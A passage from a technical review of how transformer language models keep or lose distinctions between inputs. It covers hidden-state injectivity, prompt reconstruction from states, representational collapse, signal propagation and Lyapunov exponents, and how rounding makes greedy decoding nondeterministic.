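In a real transformer, the squared distance between two prompts' states is an analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. So if even one choice of weights separates the two prompts, the weights that give them the same state have measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a choice for any two different prompts. If the last tokens differ, they choose weights that let only the token and position vectors affect the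 state. If the prompts differ earlier instead, one attention head can attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that give any pair the same state also have measure zero.

Training for any finite number of gradient steps keeps the probability of a collision at zero. Each step is an analytic map that, outside a negligible set of weights, only stretches and bends the space of weights locally. So it can't flatten a region with volume into a set without volume, such as the set of weights that produce collisions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the argument from hidden states to the model's next-token probabilities.

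The theorem sets no minimum distance, however. Two states that differ by 10⁻³⁰ satisfy it.

### The search for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances in practice using 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code. They compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all, and found no collisions, defined as pairs whose states agreed in every coordinate to within about one part in 100,000. The table gives the smallest distance in each model.

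| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4 (14B, 4-bit weights) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (4-bit weights) | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The smallest distance between the vectors for two distinct inputs grows with depth in every model, but the vectors tend to get longer too, so the pairs may not be better separated relative to vector length. Model size has no consistent effect on this distance across model families. The state vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a distance of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.000016 per coordinate.

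The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical code snippets, one of which had extra newlines at the end. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance between prompts rose with prompt length at first and then levelled off, so longer prompts of ordinary text showed no sign of converging.

Nikolaou and colleagues also took the ten closest prompts, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs without finding a collision. This is a relatively easy test because nearly all of the pairs differ in their last token, and that token's vector reaches the final state directly through the residual stream. A harder test used 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each followed by the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so all of the prompts end in the same tokens and have the same correct answer,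 "dog". The smallest final-layer distance was still 3.5 in Mistral, 6.2 in Llama and 18.9 in Phi-4-mini.

Storing the weights less precisely did not produce collisions either. In a separate comparison, the smallest final-layer distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 1.27 with 32-bit weights, 6.60 with 8-bit weights and 2.28 with 4-bit weights. But rounding the weights mainly changes the function the model computes, and the states can still take finely spaced values. Rounding the activations tests more directly whether nearby states merge. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no exact collisions in Llama-3 or Qwen models with 8-bit activations, and a modest number with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers.

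### Recovering a prompt from its states

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states at one layer. Because of causal masking, the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. SIPIT tries tokens in the first position until the resulting state matches the recorded one, then keeps that token and moves to the next one. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

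SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. Recovery still works when the recorded states contain errors, if those errors are smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

This procedure needs the states at every position. In exact arithmetic, the last-token state alone also identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) states that all language models are invertible when the inputs are restricted to real token sequences, but that this matters in practice only if someone can find the inverse.

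The best available methods for reconstructing an input from a single state are approximate. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct Wikipedia passages from one last-token state in Llama-3.1-8B. Word overlap with the original, scored out of 1, fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token passages. The decoders recovered the general topic much better than the wording. A better decoder might recover more, so these scores are lower limits on what the state contains, but they suggest that the details of long prompts are hard to recover from one state.

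### Why long, repetitive prompts converge

If a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens, changing one token moves the head's output by only 1/n of the distance between the old and new tokens' vectors. This dilution, which also makes parity hard for transformers, brings the representations of different prompts closer together.

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that this dilution can lead to what they call representational collapse. Their theorem compares a prompt with the same prompt plus one more copy of its last token. If all vectors are bounded and positional information fades to nothing with distance, the two last-token states become arbitrarily close as the prompt grows. Both final positions start from the same vector and attend to the same tokens, except for the extra copy, whose share of the attention shrinks towards zero. The first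 layer's outputs are therefore nearly equal, and the same argument applies to each later layer. If the last tokens differed, the residual stream could keep their states apart.

Counting is one task this affects. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens of instructions followed by k ones, and a head attends to every token equally. The head's output then depends on k only through the share of ones, k/(k + 20). The last column gives this share rounded to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits.

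| k | Share with k ones | Share with k + 1 ones | Difference | Shares in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3333 | 0.3548 | 0.02 | 0.3340 and 0.3555 |
| 50 | 0.7143 | 0.7183 | 0.004 | 0.7148 and 0.7188 |
| 200 | 0.9091 | 0.9095 | 0.0004 | both 0.9102 |
| 1,000 | 0.9804 | 0.9804 | 0.00002 | both 0.9805 |

The difference shrinks even faster than 1/n because the extra token resembles most of the tokens already in the average.

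Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. When they asked it to count the 1s in a string of 1s, adding another 1 changed the final-layer representation by an amount close to machine precision once the string had about 50 digits. The difference also shrank with random digits, but more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart.

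They also tested Gemini 1.5, a much larger model, but examined only its answers. When asked for the last digit of a run of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" incorrectly at a length of about 300. It did better when the zero came first. When asked to sum or count ones, it answered 100 far more often than any other number.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the last-digit task, because the two strings the model must distinguish end in different digits. Barbero and colleagues attribute that result to over-squashing. Information about a token can reach the final position through every later token, so early tokens have many more routes than late ones. The paper's formula is an upper bound on sensitivity, so it shows only that late tokens might have little influence. A hint that the answer was not necessarily 1 helped Gemini considerably, so the zero must still have been available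 somewhere in the model, probably in the states at earlier positions.

How soon states converge depends on how evenly the heads spread their attention. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, as Lee (2025) notes in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*. If one token's score is 10 higher than every other score, it gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of each other token. It then receives 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens, 69% among 10,000 and only 2% among a million. If scores are bounded, a long enough input will always dilute attention, but a head that attends sharply can avoid most of this dilution at ordinary lengths.

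Changing how attention works can prevent convergence. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give zero weight, and constructs an example in which the two states stay at least a fixed distance apart however long the prompt is. Barbero and colleagues recommend limiting each head to a window of recent tokens, which stops n from growing. They acknowledge that rotary position encoding, which Gemma uses, does not always make positional information fade with distance. The theorem may therefore not apply exactly to Gemma, although the measurements suggest it describes the model's behaviour on repeated digits.

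### Attention to the first token as a brake on mixing

Trained models seem to have a way to limit excessive averaging. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text with no content of its own. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this lets a head have almost no effect when no update would be useful. They examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The marker contributes a very short vector, so the head barely changes the residual stream when it attends there.

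If this behaviour limits mixing, models with more layers or longer training texts should need more of it. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Among small models trained on equal amounts of text, the pattern was almost absent in those trained on 128-token sequences and much more common in those trained on longer ones.

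The researchers tested the effect directly by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much more when they removed the start marker. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model trained with the marker may break without it. In one of their own small models, removing the marker raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

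Heavy attention to the first token keeps the vectors at different positions of one prompt from blending, but it doesn't directly keep two prompts apart. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over n others, changing one of those others moves the head's output by 0.2/n, instead of 1/n with no attention on the first token. This head therefore separates two prompts less. The benefit for telling prompts apart has to come from other heads that attend sharply to the differing word, while inactive heads like this one add little to obscure it.

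### Different, equal after rounding, or different but unused

The two theorems are compatible. Injectivity guarantees a positive distance between the states of any two distinct prompts up to a fixed length, and collapse means that this distance approaches zero for certain pairs as the prompts grow. A distance can approach zero and still be positive at every length, just as the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are all positive.

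Rounding removes the guarantee that distinct prompts produce distinct states. In Llama-3.1-8B, a last-token state consists of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. Almost all of these prompts are random strings of tokens, however, so this count doesn't show whether prompts made of ordinary text share states.

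Ordinary prompts rarely collide exactly, even when their states are closer than the rounding step. If two states differ by 1% of a step in each of 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate has about a 1% chance of rounding to a different value, so the stored states would differ in about 40 places. Searching for exact collisions is therefore a lenient test of whether prompts stay distinct, because it can find none even when the remaining differences are mostly accidents of rounding.

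A model can also keep two states clearly apart and still answer wrongly. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested five small Llama and Qwen models on counting repeated words. A linear readout could recover the count from the activations of all five, but only two counted correctly. In the other three, a single MLP block wrote a fixed wrong answer. Wrong counts are therefore poor evidence that states have collapsed together unless someone has also measured the states.

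The same caution applies to copying. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), two models copied sequences perfectly up to 420 and 448 items, far below their input limits. Beyond that, one dropped whole blocks and the other duplicated content. Because a model can look back at the source before copying each token, these errors seem more like losing track of position than losing the items. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer with rotary position encoding can copy binary strings exactly, so the architecture does not make copying impossible.

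None of these experiments measures how often the representations of ordinary prompts are too close to tell apart. The collision searches mostly compare unrelated texts, and the collapse experiments use unusually repetitive ones. A better test would take ordinary prompts of many lengths and change one word or digit in each so that the correct continuation changes. It would run both versions in the number format used in deployment and compare the distance between their representations with the numerical noise. That noise can be measured by running the same prompt in batches of different sizes, which can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding errors. The rate of effective collisions would be the share of edited pairs that are closer together than the noise. For the other pairs, a linear readout could test whether the difference is easy to extract, and the model's answers would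 show whether the model uses it.

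## Whether small differences grow from layer to layer

In every model that Nikolaou and colleagues tested, the smallest distance between any two prompts' states grew with depth. But the closest pair may differ from layer to layer, so this doesn't show whether the layers amplify small differences. Amplification would make fine differences easier for later layers to detect, but it would also enlarge errors. Shrinking differences would reduce both.

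### Order and chaos in random networks

The theory starts with untrained networks, because random weights make it possible to calculate how much small differences grow on average. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, analysed a recurrent network of N units with random connections. For large N, its activity is stationary when the gain, which sets the strength of the connections, is low, and becomes chaotic when the gain passes a critical value. The Lyapunov exponent, which is the rate at which small differences grow, rises gradually from zero at that value, so a network just past the transition is only weakly chaotic. According to Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, the transition is abrupt for some activation functions.

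In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), Poole, Lahiri and colleagues found a similar transition in feedforward networks, with layers in place of time steps. They drew the weights from a Gaussian with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the layer width, and the biases from another Gaussian.

Suppose two inputs produce slightly different activity in one layer. Each unit's activation function multiplies its difference by its slope, φ′. Each unit in the next layer then adds up these differences with random weights of mean zero, so on average the cross terms cancel and only the squares remain. The squared difference therefore grows per layer by the factor

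χ = σ_w² × (average of φ′(h)² over the units),

where h is the input to a unit. In a wide network h has a Gaussian distribution, and with a saturating activation function its variance usually settles within about four layers. The distance itself changes by √χ per layer, so the exponent is half of ln χ.

| χ | Squared difference after 100 layers | Distance after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | × 0.00003 | × 0.005 |
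| 0.99 | × 0.37 | × 0.61 |
| 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 1.01 | × 2.7 | × 1.6 |
| 1.1 | × 14,000 | × 117 |

In a tanh network without biases, if σ_w² is 0.9, activity shrinks towards zero, where tanh has a slope of 1, so χ is 0.9. If σ_w² is 2, activity persists and pushes many units onto the flatter parts of tanh. The average squared slope falls to about 0.55, so χ is about 1.1.

When χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, and after enough layers it gives all inputs nearly the same representation. When χ is above 1, the representations of nearby inputs move apart until they reach a typical distance that doesn't depend on how close the inputs were. The factor of 14,000 therefore applies only to differences small enough to grow that much before reaching this distance.

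A χ above 1 doesn't establish chaos on its own, because differences can grow without chaos in a ReLU network, as they do under repeated doubling in the first section. The slope of a ReLU unit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so χ is σ_w²/2, and a weight variance of 2.2 gives χ = 1.1. But without biases, the squared length of the whole activity vector is also multiplied by 1.1 at each layer, so the difference stays the same size relative to the vector.

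Poole and colleagues saw the chaotic phase as a source of computational power. When they passed a circle of inputs through a chaotic random network, the circle became a tangled curve whose total curvature grew exponentially with depth. They also proved that no shallow network can compute such functions efficiently. This would fit the second view, in which later layers must separate states that start close together, but a network also has to be trainable.

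### Why deep networks train best near a factor of 1

Training sends an error signal backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) that in layers of equal width, the squared size of this signal is also multiplied by χ at each layer, under the approximation that the forward and backward passes use independent weights. With 100 layers and a χ of 0.9, the signal's squared size falls to 0.00003 of its original value by the first layer, so the early weights hardly change. With a χ of 1.1, it grows to 14,000 times its original value and training becomes unstable.

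Schoenholz and colleagues defined a depth scale, the number of layers over which the correlation between two inputs moves most of the way to its final value. In the ordered phase, this scale is −1/ln χ, which is 9.5 layers when χ is 0.9, 99.5 layers when χ is 0.99, and infinite when χ is 1. The researchers trained networks of many depths on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that training succeeded when the depth was not much greater than this scale.

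Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, removes the critical point. Identical inputs drift apart when they pass through different sets of active units. Schoenholz and colleagues found that even a small amount of dropout limits how deep a random network can be and still train.

A χ of 1 means only that the squared stretch averages 1 over all directions. With 1,000 directions, this can hold even if the network stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks the others by about 5% on average. The 2023 review *Neural networks* notes that the largest stretch can still grow linearly with depth at the critical point. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, therefore studied the stronger condition that all singular values of the Jacobian are close to 1, which can speed up learning dramatically. The 2023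 review also reports that later work used this condition to train networks of 10,000 layers without normalisation. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) concludes that starting at the critical point is necessary but not sufficient for the best training.

*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that this literature never defines the "signal" that is supposed to pass through a network, and treats a change in the correlation between inputs as a loss of signal. The objection is fair, since a network could bring all its inputs close together and still keep them distinct. But the argument about vanishing and exploding gradients doesn't depend on how "signal" is defined.

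### What residual connections and normalisation change

A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so a small difference u becomes u plus the block's response to u. In a random network, the response points in a direction unrelated to u, so the squared lengths of the two add. If the block alone has a growth factor of a, the growth factor with the residual connection is 1 + a. This can't be less than 1, so differences and gradients no longer vanish on average, but they can still explode. Over 100 blocks, an a of 0.1 gives a total growth factor of 14,000 again, while scaling the blocks down until a is 0.01 gives 2.7.

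Normalisation slows the growth further. In most language models, each block reads a copy of the residual stream that layer normalisation has rescaled to a standard length. As an idealised case, suppose the stream starts with a squared length of 1, each block adds an unrelated vector of squared length 1, and a is 1 when the stream has length 1. As the stream lengthens, the rescaling shrinks small differences in the copy, so a falls to 1/2 for the second block, 1/3 for the third and so on. The growth factors are then 2/1, 3/2, 4/3 and so on, and their product after 100 blocks is 101. Without rescaling, it would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The squared length of the stream has also grown to 101, so the difference has not grown relative to the stream.

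*Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) compares three versions of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The version without normalisation diverged in every training run, while the ordinary version trained successfully in all five. The third version, which normalised only the vectors from which attention computes its scores, also trained successfully every time. Each score multiplies two vectors derived from the stream, so without normalisation, doubling the length of the stream's vectors makes the scores four times as large. This sensitivity of attention seems to have caused more of the instability than the growth of the stream itself.

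### Why a forward pass has only finite-time exponents

A Lyapunov exponent averages growth over a run long enough for the average to settle. A recurrent network can apply the same map indefinitely, but a forward pass uses each layer once, and each layer has different weights. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that language models have between 6 and about 100 layers. *Dynamics to decision* (2026), a theory of deep classifiers, therefore treats the finite-time exponent as the natural measure. This exponent is the logarithm of the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the input to layer L, divided by L. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which studies language-model Jacobians, also defines finite-time exponents.

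A finite-time exponent depends on the output's units. Multiplying the last layer's output by 1,000 adds ln(1,000)/L to the exponent, which is 0.58 for 12 layers but only 0.0007 for a run of 10,000 steps. Rescaling the output can therefore turn a shallow network's negative exponent positive without changing how the network processes its input.

Even a map that shrinks all differences in the long run can stretch them at first. For example, the map from (x, y) to (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y) takes (0, 1) to (10, 0.5) in one step. The vector becomes about ten times as long, but after ten steps its length is only about 0.2. The long-run exponent is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, while the finite-time exponent for a single step is about 2.3. The initial stretch can't be predicted from the eigenvalues, which are both 0.5.

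Calling a single forward pass "chaotic" therefore means little more than that it enlarges some small differences, and Poole and colleagues themselves used the term "transient chaos". The word "chaotic" fits better when a model feeds its generated text back into itself, or when a transformer applies the same block repeatedly. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) runs these looped transformers for 60 repeats and averages the growth rate over a window of repeats. A negative average means that very small errors shrink along the path the model follows.

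### Ridges between classes

In a trained network of finite depth, the exponent varies from input to input. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) mapped this variation in fully connected tanh networks. In the first task, the networks had to separate 40,000 points in a plane into two classes with a circular boundary. In narrow, deep networks, the exponent was large and positive along a ridge that followed the boundary. Small differences across the ridge grew the most, while differences along it shrank.

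The height of the ridge depended more on the task than on the depth. If the nearest points on opposite sides of the boundary are 0.01 apart and the network has to make their outputs differ by about 1, it needs a total stretch of about 100. That means an exponent of 1.15 over 4 layers or 0.29 over 16. Storm and colleagues found that the total stretch on the ridge leveled off as they added layers.

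Training also made the initial weights matter less. Storm and colleagues initialised networks with 8 layers of 50 units in three ways, so that most exponents started out negative, close to zero or positive. During training, all three distributions of exponents moved towards one centred on zero, because the networks needed positive exponents near the boundary and negative ones elsewhere.

Storm and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST, using a network with 16 layers of 20 units. The exponents were small or negative for typical examples of each digit and much larger between the digits. Images with larger exponents were misclassified more often, and the predictions of ten networks trained from different starting weights differed more on them. When they changed a 9 step by step until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose as the image approached the boundary between the two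 digits and fell again beyond it.

The third view predicts this pattern of insensitive regions separated by narrow sensitive boundaries, but the pattern faded as the layers got wider. A wide enough layer can spread the inputs across so many dimensions that the output weights can separate them without a steep ridge. Storm and colleagues confirmed that training only the output weights of a wide random network gave fairly good accuracy, although training all the weights was better. These experiments can't show whether language models have ridges, because language models have very wide layers. The stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found suggest that something similar occurs along some paths between prompts.

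Ridges can also be steeper than a task requires. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) trains small networks to classify points in a plane, with a penalty on large exponents, and reports that the penalty makes the networks more robust to adversarial changes.

### Displacing the residual stream

In *Transformer Dynamics* (2025), Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether Llama 3.1 8B recovers from disturbances to its internal state. They ran the model on the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." and replaced the residual stream's state at a chosen layer with points from a grid. The grid lay on the plane of the two directions in which the residual stream varied most. They then followed the altered state through the later layers.

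States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 moved back towards the original path. States displaced at layer 0 often ended far from it, and those displaced at layer 31 ended even further away. The failure at layer 31 gives little information about the model, because Llama has 32 layers, numbered from 0, so almost none remained to correct the change.

Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model may correct its own errors. However, they tracked the recovery only in the plane, and the replacement erased whatever the original state contained in the other 4,094 dimensions. Two states can be close in the plane but differ greatly outside it. The paths could also converge in the plane without any correction if later layers add similar large vectors to every state. The displacements were large, and Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the model may respond differently to subtle changes. A model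 can recover from a large displacement and still amplify a very small one, so this experiment doesn't determine the sign of any exponent.

### How trained layers combine their stretching

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured the response to very small changes by computing the exact Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B for 1,000 Wikipedia passages. For OLMo they also had the random starting weights and a checkpoint from the middle of training, so they could separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

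They multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers and calculated the effective rank of the product. The effective rank is m if the product stretches m directions equally and removes all others, and lower if it stretches them unevenly. For the whole of Llama it was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096, and for Gemma it was 5.9. In OLMo it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards.

Fernando and Guitchounts show that a few directions dominate Llama's response to small changes. Their conclusion that only about seven directions "survive end-to-end" doesn't follow, because differences in other directions may still reach the last layer at a size that the model can use. Suppose a network stretches one direction 1,000-fold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged. No difference has shrunk, but the effective rank is only 1.06 because it weights each direction by its squared stretch.

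Looking only at eigenvalues would have missed much of this effect. In Llama's middle layers, only 17–30% of them indicate expansion. Fernando and Guitchounts removed the part of each Jacobian that allows stretching without large eigenvalues, like the 10 in the map above, and kept the eigenvalues unchanged. Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4, and the overall size of the product fell by several orders of magnitude, so the temporary stretching accounts for much of the growth across the model.

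Farid studied how the amount of stretching changes during training, using public checkpoints of Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers). He measured the stretch along the most stretched direction of each layer and of the whole stack. The per-layer exponents in the table exclude growth that comes only from the residual stream getting longer. Coherence is the logarithm of the whole stack's stretch divided by the sum of the logarithms of the separate layers' stretches. It would be 1 if the most stretched directions of successive layers lined up perfectly.

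| | Pythia-70M, before training | Pythia-70M, after | Pythia-160M, before training | Pythia-160M, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent per layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Equivalent stretch per layer | 2.1 | 10 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Individual layers became much more sensitive, but the strongest stretch of the whole stack rose only from about 200-fold to about 1,000-fold in both models. With perfect coherence, the stretch in Pythia-70M would have been about 10⁸-fold. The product of the layers' separate maxima greatly overstates the sensitivity of these models, for the same reason that the product of spectral norms did in the first section.

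Even the 1,000-fold stretch overstates how much differences grow, because the residual stream itself also gets longer. Farid's rounded averages imply that the stream lengthens by a factor of roughly 100 or more in both trained models. Relative to the stream's length, the strongest stretch would be about tenfold or less, both before and after training. This estimate is rough. A few very large activations may account for most of the length, and differences in the other activations could then grow more than the estimate suggests.

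Farid interprets the fall in coherence as a loss of alignment between successive layers, but training may instead have lowered coherence by concentrating each layer's stretching in fewer directions. Two layers that double every direction have a coherence of 1, even though neither stretches any direction more than another and so there is nothing to align. If each layer instead stretches a single direction tenfold and leaves the others unchanged, and the two stretched directions are at right angles, the coherence is 0.5. Fernando and Guitchounts' results favour the second explanation. In all three of their models, the directions that one layer stretched most overlapped with those to which the next layer responded most no more than chance or only slightly more, and this was already true of OLMo before training.

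Farid's paper is a single-author preprint, and this experiment used two small models, eight prompts and contexts of 16 tokens. Farid proposes repeating it with full Jacobian spectra across the checkpoints of models with more than a billion parameters. Fernando and Guitchounts have done part of this for OLMo, but they use effective rank, which measures how unevenly a model stretches differences, not how much. Their matrices also cover only the 4,096 dimensions at a single token position, so they leave out changes that reach that position from earlier tokens through attention. The difference between "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would reach a later token this way.

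Researchers still need to measure how realistic small differences grow through every layer of a large current model, relative to the length of the residual stream. They could change one word early in a prompt and record how far the last-token state moves at each layer. For comparison, they could add random changes of the same initial size at the same position, and search for the change that grows most. If the effect of the edited word grew much more than the random changes, the model would be selectively amplifying meaningful differences. If all the changes grew at about the same rate as the stream, the layers would be carrying differences forward without amplifying them. Tracking a small change through the layers takes little more computation than an ordinary forward pass, so the main requirement is access to the model's weights.

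## Whether small differences grow as a model generates text

Each forward pass produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, appends it to the context and runs again. A small difference between two runs changes the text only if it changes which token has the highest logit.

### Near ties

Token choice erases most small differences between two runs and greatly enlarges a few. Suppose the two leading tokens have logits of 10.00 and 9.99. A disturbance that shifts their difference by 0.02 in favour of the second token changes the choice, and the two runs then continue from contexts that differ by a whole token. If the leading token is ahead by 3, the same shift doesn't change the choice, and both runs add the same token to their contexts.

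The erasure is incomplete because a transformer also attends to the vectors it computed at earlier positions. Small differences remain in those vectors, and many tokens later they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. This is more likely to happen in longer texts. If a disturbance changes one choice in 200 on average, two texts of 256 tokens match completely only 28% of the time.

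Near ties matter less under random sampling than under greedy decoding. With a gap of 0.01 between two tokens, a shift of 0.02 changes their probabilities by about 0.5 percentage points, so two runs that use the same random numbers would choose differently in about one in 200 such ties. With a gap of 3, the runs would choose differently about once in 1,100 choices, whereas under greedy decoding the same shift would never change the choice.

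### Rounding as a source of small differences

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding the small numbers to 1 separately, one after the other, gives 1, because each is less than half the gap.

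The order of additions can depend on the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, which varies with the server's load. Willison (2025) quotes He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that this variation is the main reason language-model services give different outputs for the same prompt.

The number format can also change the generated text. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in bfloat16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with three more significant binary digits. Depending on the model and task, the two formats produced different texts for 49–100% of prompts. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the texts differed on 59 of 100 school maths problems. In 30 of those 59, the two leading tokens had exactly the same score in bfloat16 at the point where the texts first differed. In texts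 that agreed, the median gap between the two leading tokens' scores was 5.9. Exact ties are common because bfloat16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so bfloat16 stores both 10.00 and 9.99 as 10, while FP16 keeps them distinct.

The rounding error that built up in TinyLlama's layers was about the same whether or not the texts diverged. Divergence depended on whether the error coincided with a small gap.

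Yuan and colleagues tested 12 configurations that varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. In one pair of runs, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in the first run, but in the second the two were practically tied and "have" won. These probabilities imply that the logit gap changed by 0.125, which is a single rounding step for bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32.

The table shows how much the length of greedy answers varied between configurations on problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition. Each entry is the standard deviation in tokens, averaged over the problems. FP32 is a 32-bit format.

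| Model | bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before answering, so a changed token can affect more text. Yuan and colleagues also found that these models' most likely next tokens often have nearly equal probabilities.

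FP32 is the simplest remedy, but it needs more memory and time. Yuan and colleagues reduce memory use by storing the weights in 16 bits and computing in 32. Du and colleagues recompute only the final projection to logits in FP32, and only when the two largest logits are less than 0.001 apart. On TinyLlama's maths problems, this raised the share of identical texts from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more.

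Another remedy is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs without this change and always matched with it, but the change added about 34% overhead. Morph sells models for editing code, so these figures need independent confirmation.

### Random changes to the prompt's vectors

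In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added small random vectors to the vectors that encode each prompt. The added vectors had lengths between 0.00025 and 0.0005, about the smallest change that 16-bit arithmetic can register. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 28 layers, then continued each prompt by greedy decoding.

In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with identical text. The distance between their hidden states could shrink while the text matched, which made the estimated Lyapunov exponent negative. Then one token differed and the distance jumped, so the estimate became positive. Exponential curves fitted these distances poorly, and Jaca and colleagues consider the number of tokens before the first difference a more robust measure than the exponent.

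They also measured how differences change within a single forward pass. The attention and MLP blocks can both stretch differences, while normalisation counteracts this, partly by removing the part of the difference that points along the state vector. Overall, differences grew in the first few layers, levelled off and then shrank in the last layers. Doubling the initial change almost exactly doubled the difference in the middle layers, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. The forward pass therefore responded smoothly, and the jumps came from token choice.

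A further test limited how far back the model could attend. With windows of intermediate size, the runs never diverged, because the disturbed prompt left the window before it had changed a token, and both windows then contained the same text. With large windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs eventually diverged. This supports the idea that token choice erases a difference unless the model can still attend to the source of that difference.

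As further evidence of chaos, Jaca and colleagues report that the last layer's states have a fractal-like structure, with a dimension far below 1,536, the layer's number of coordinates. They treat this dimension as a rough indicator because its value depends on how distance is measured. A low dimension is also weak evidence of chaos, since states that follow a repeating pattern have one too.

### Feeding back an average instead of a token

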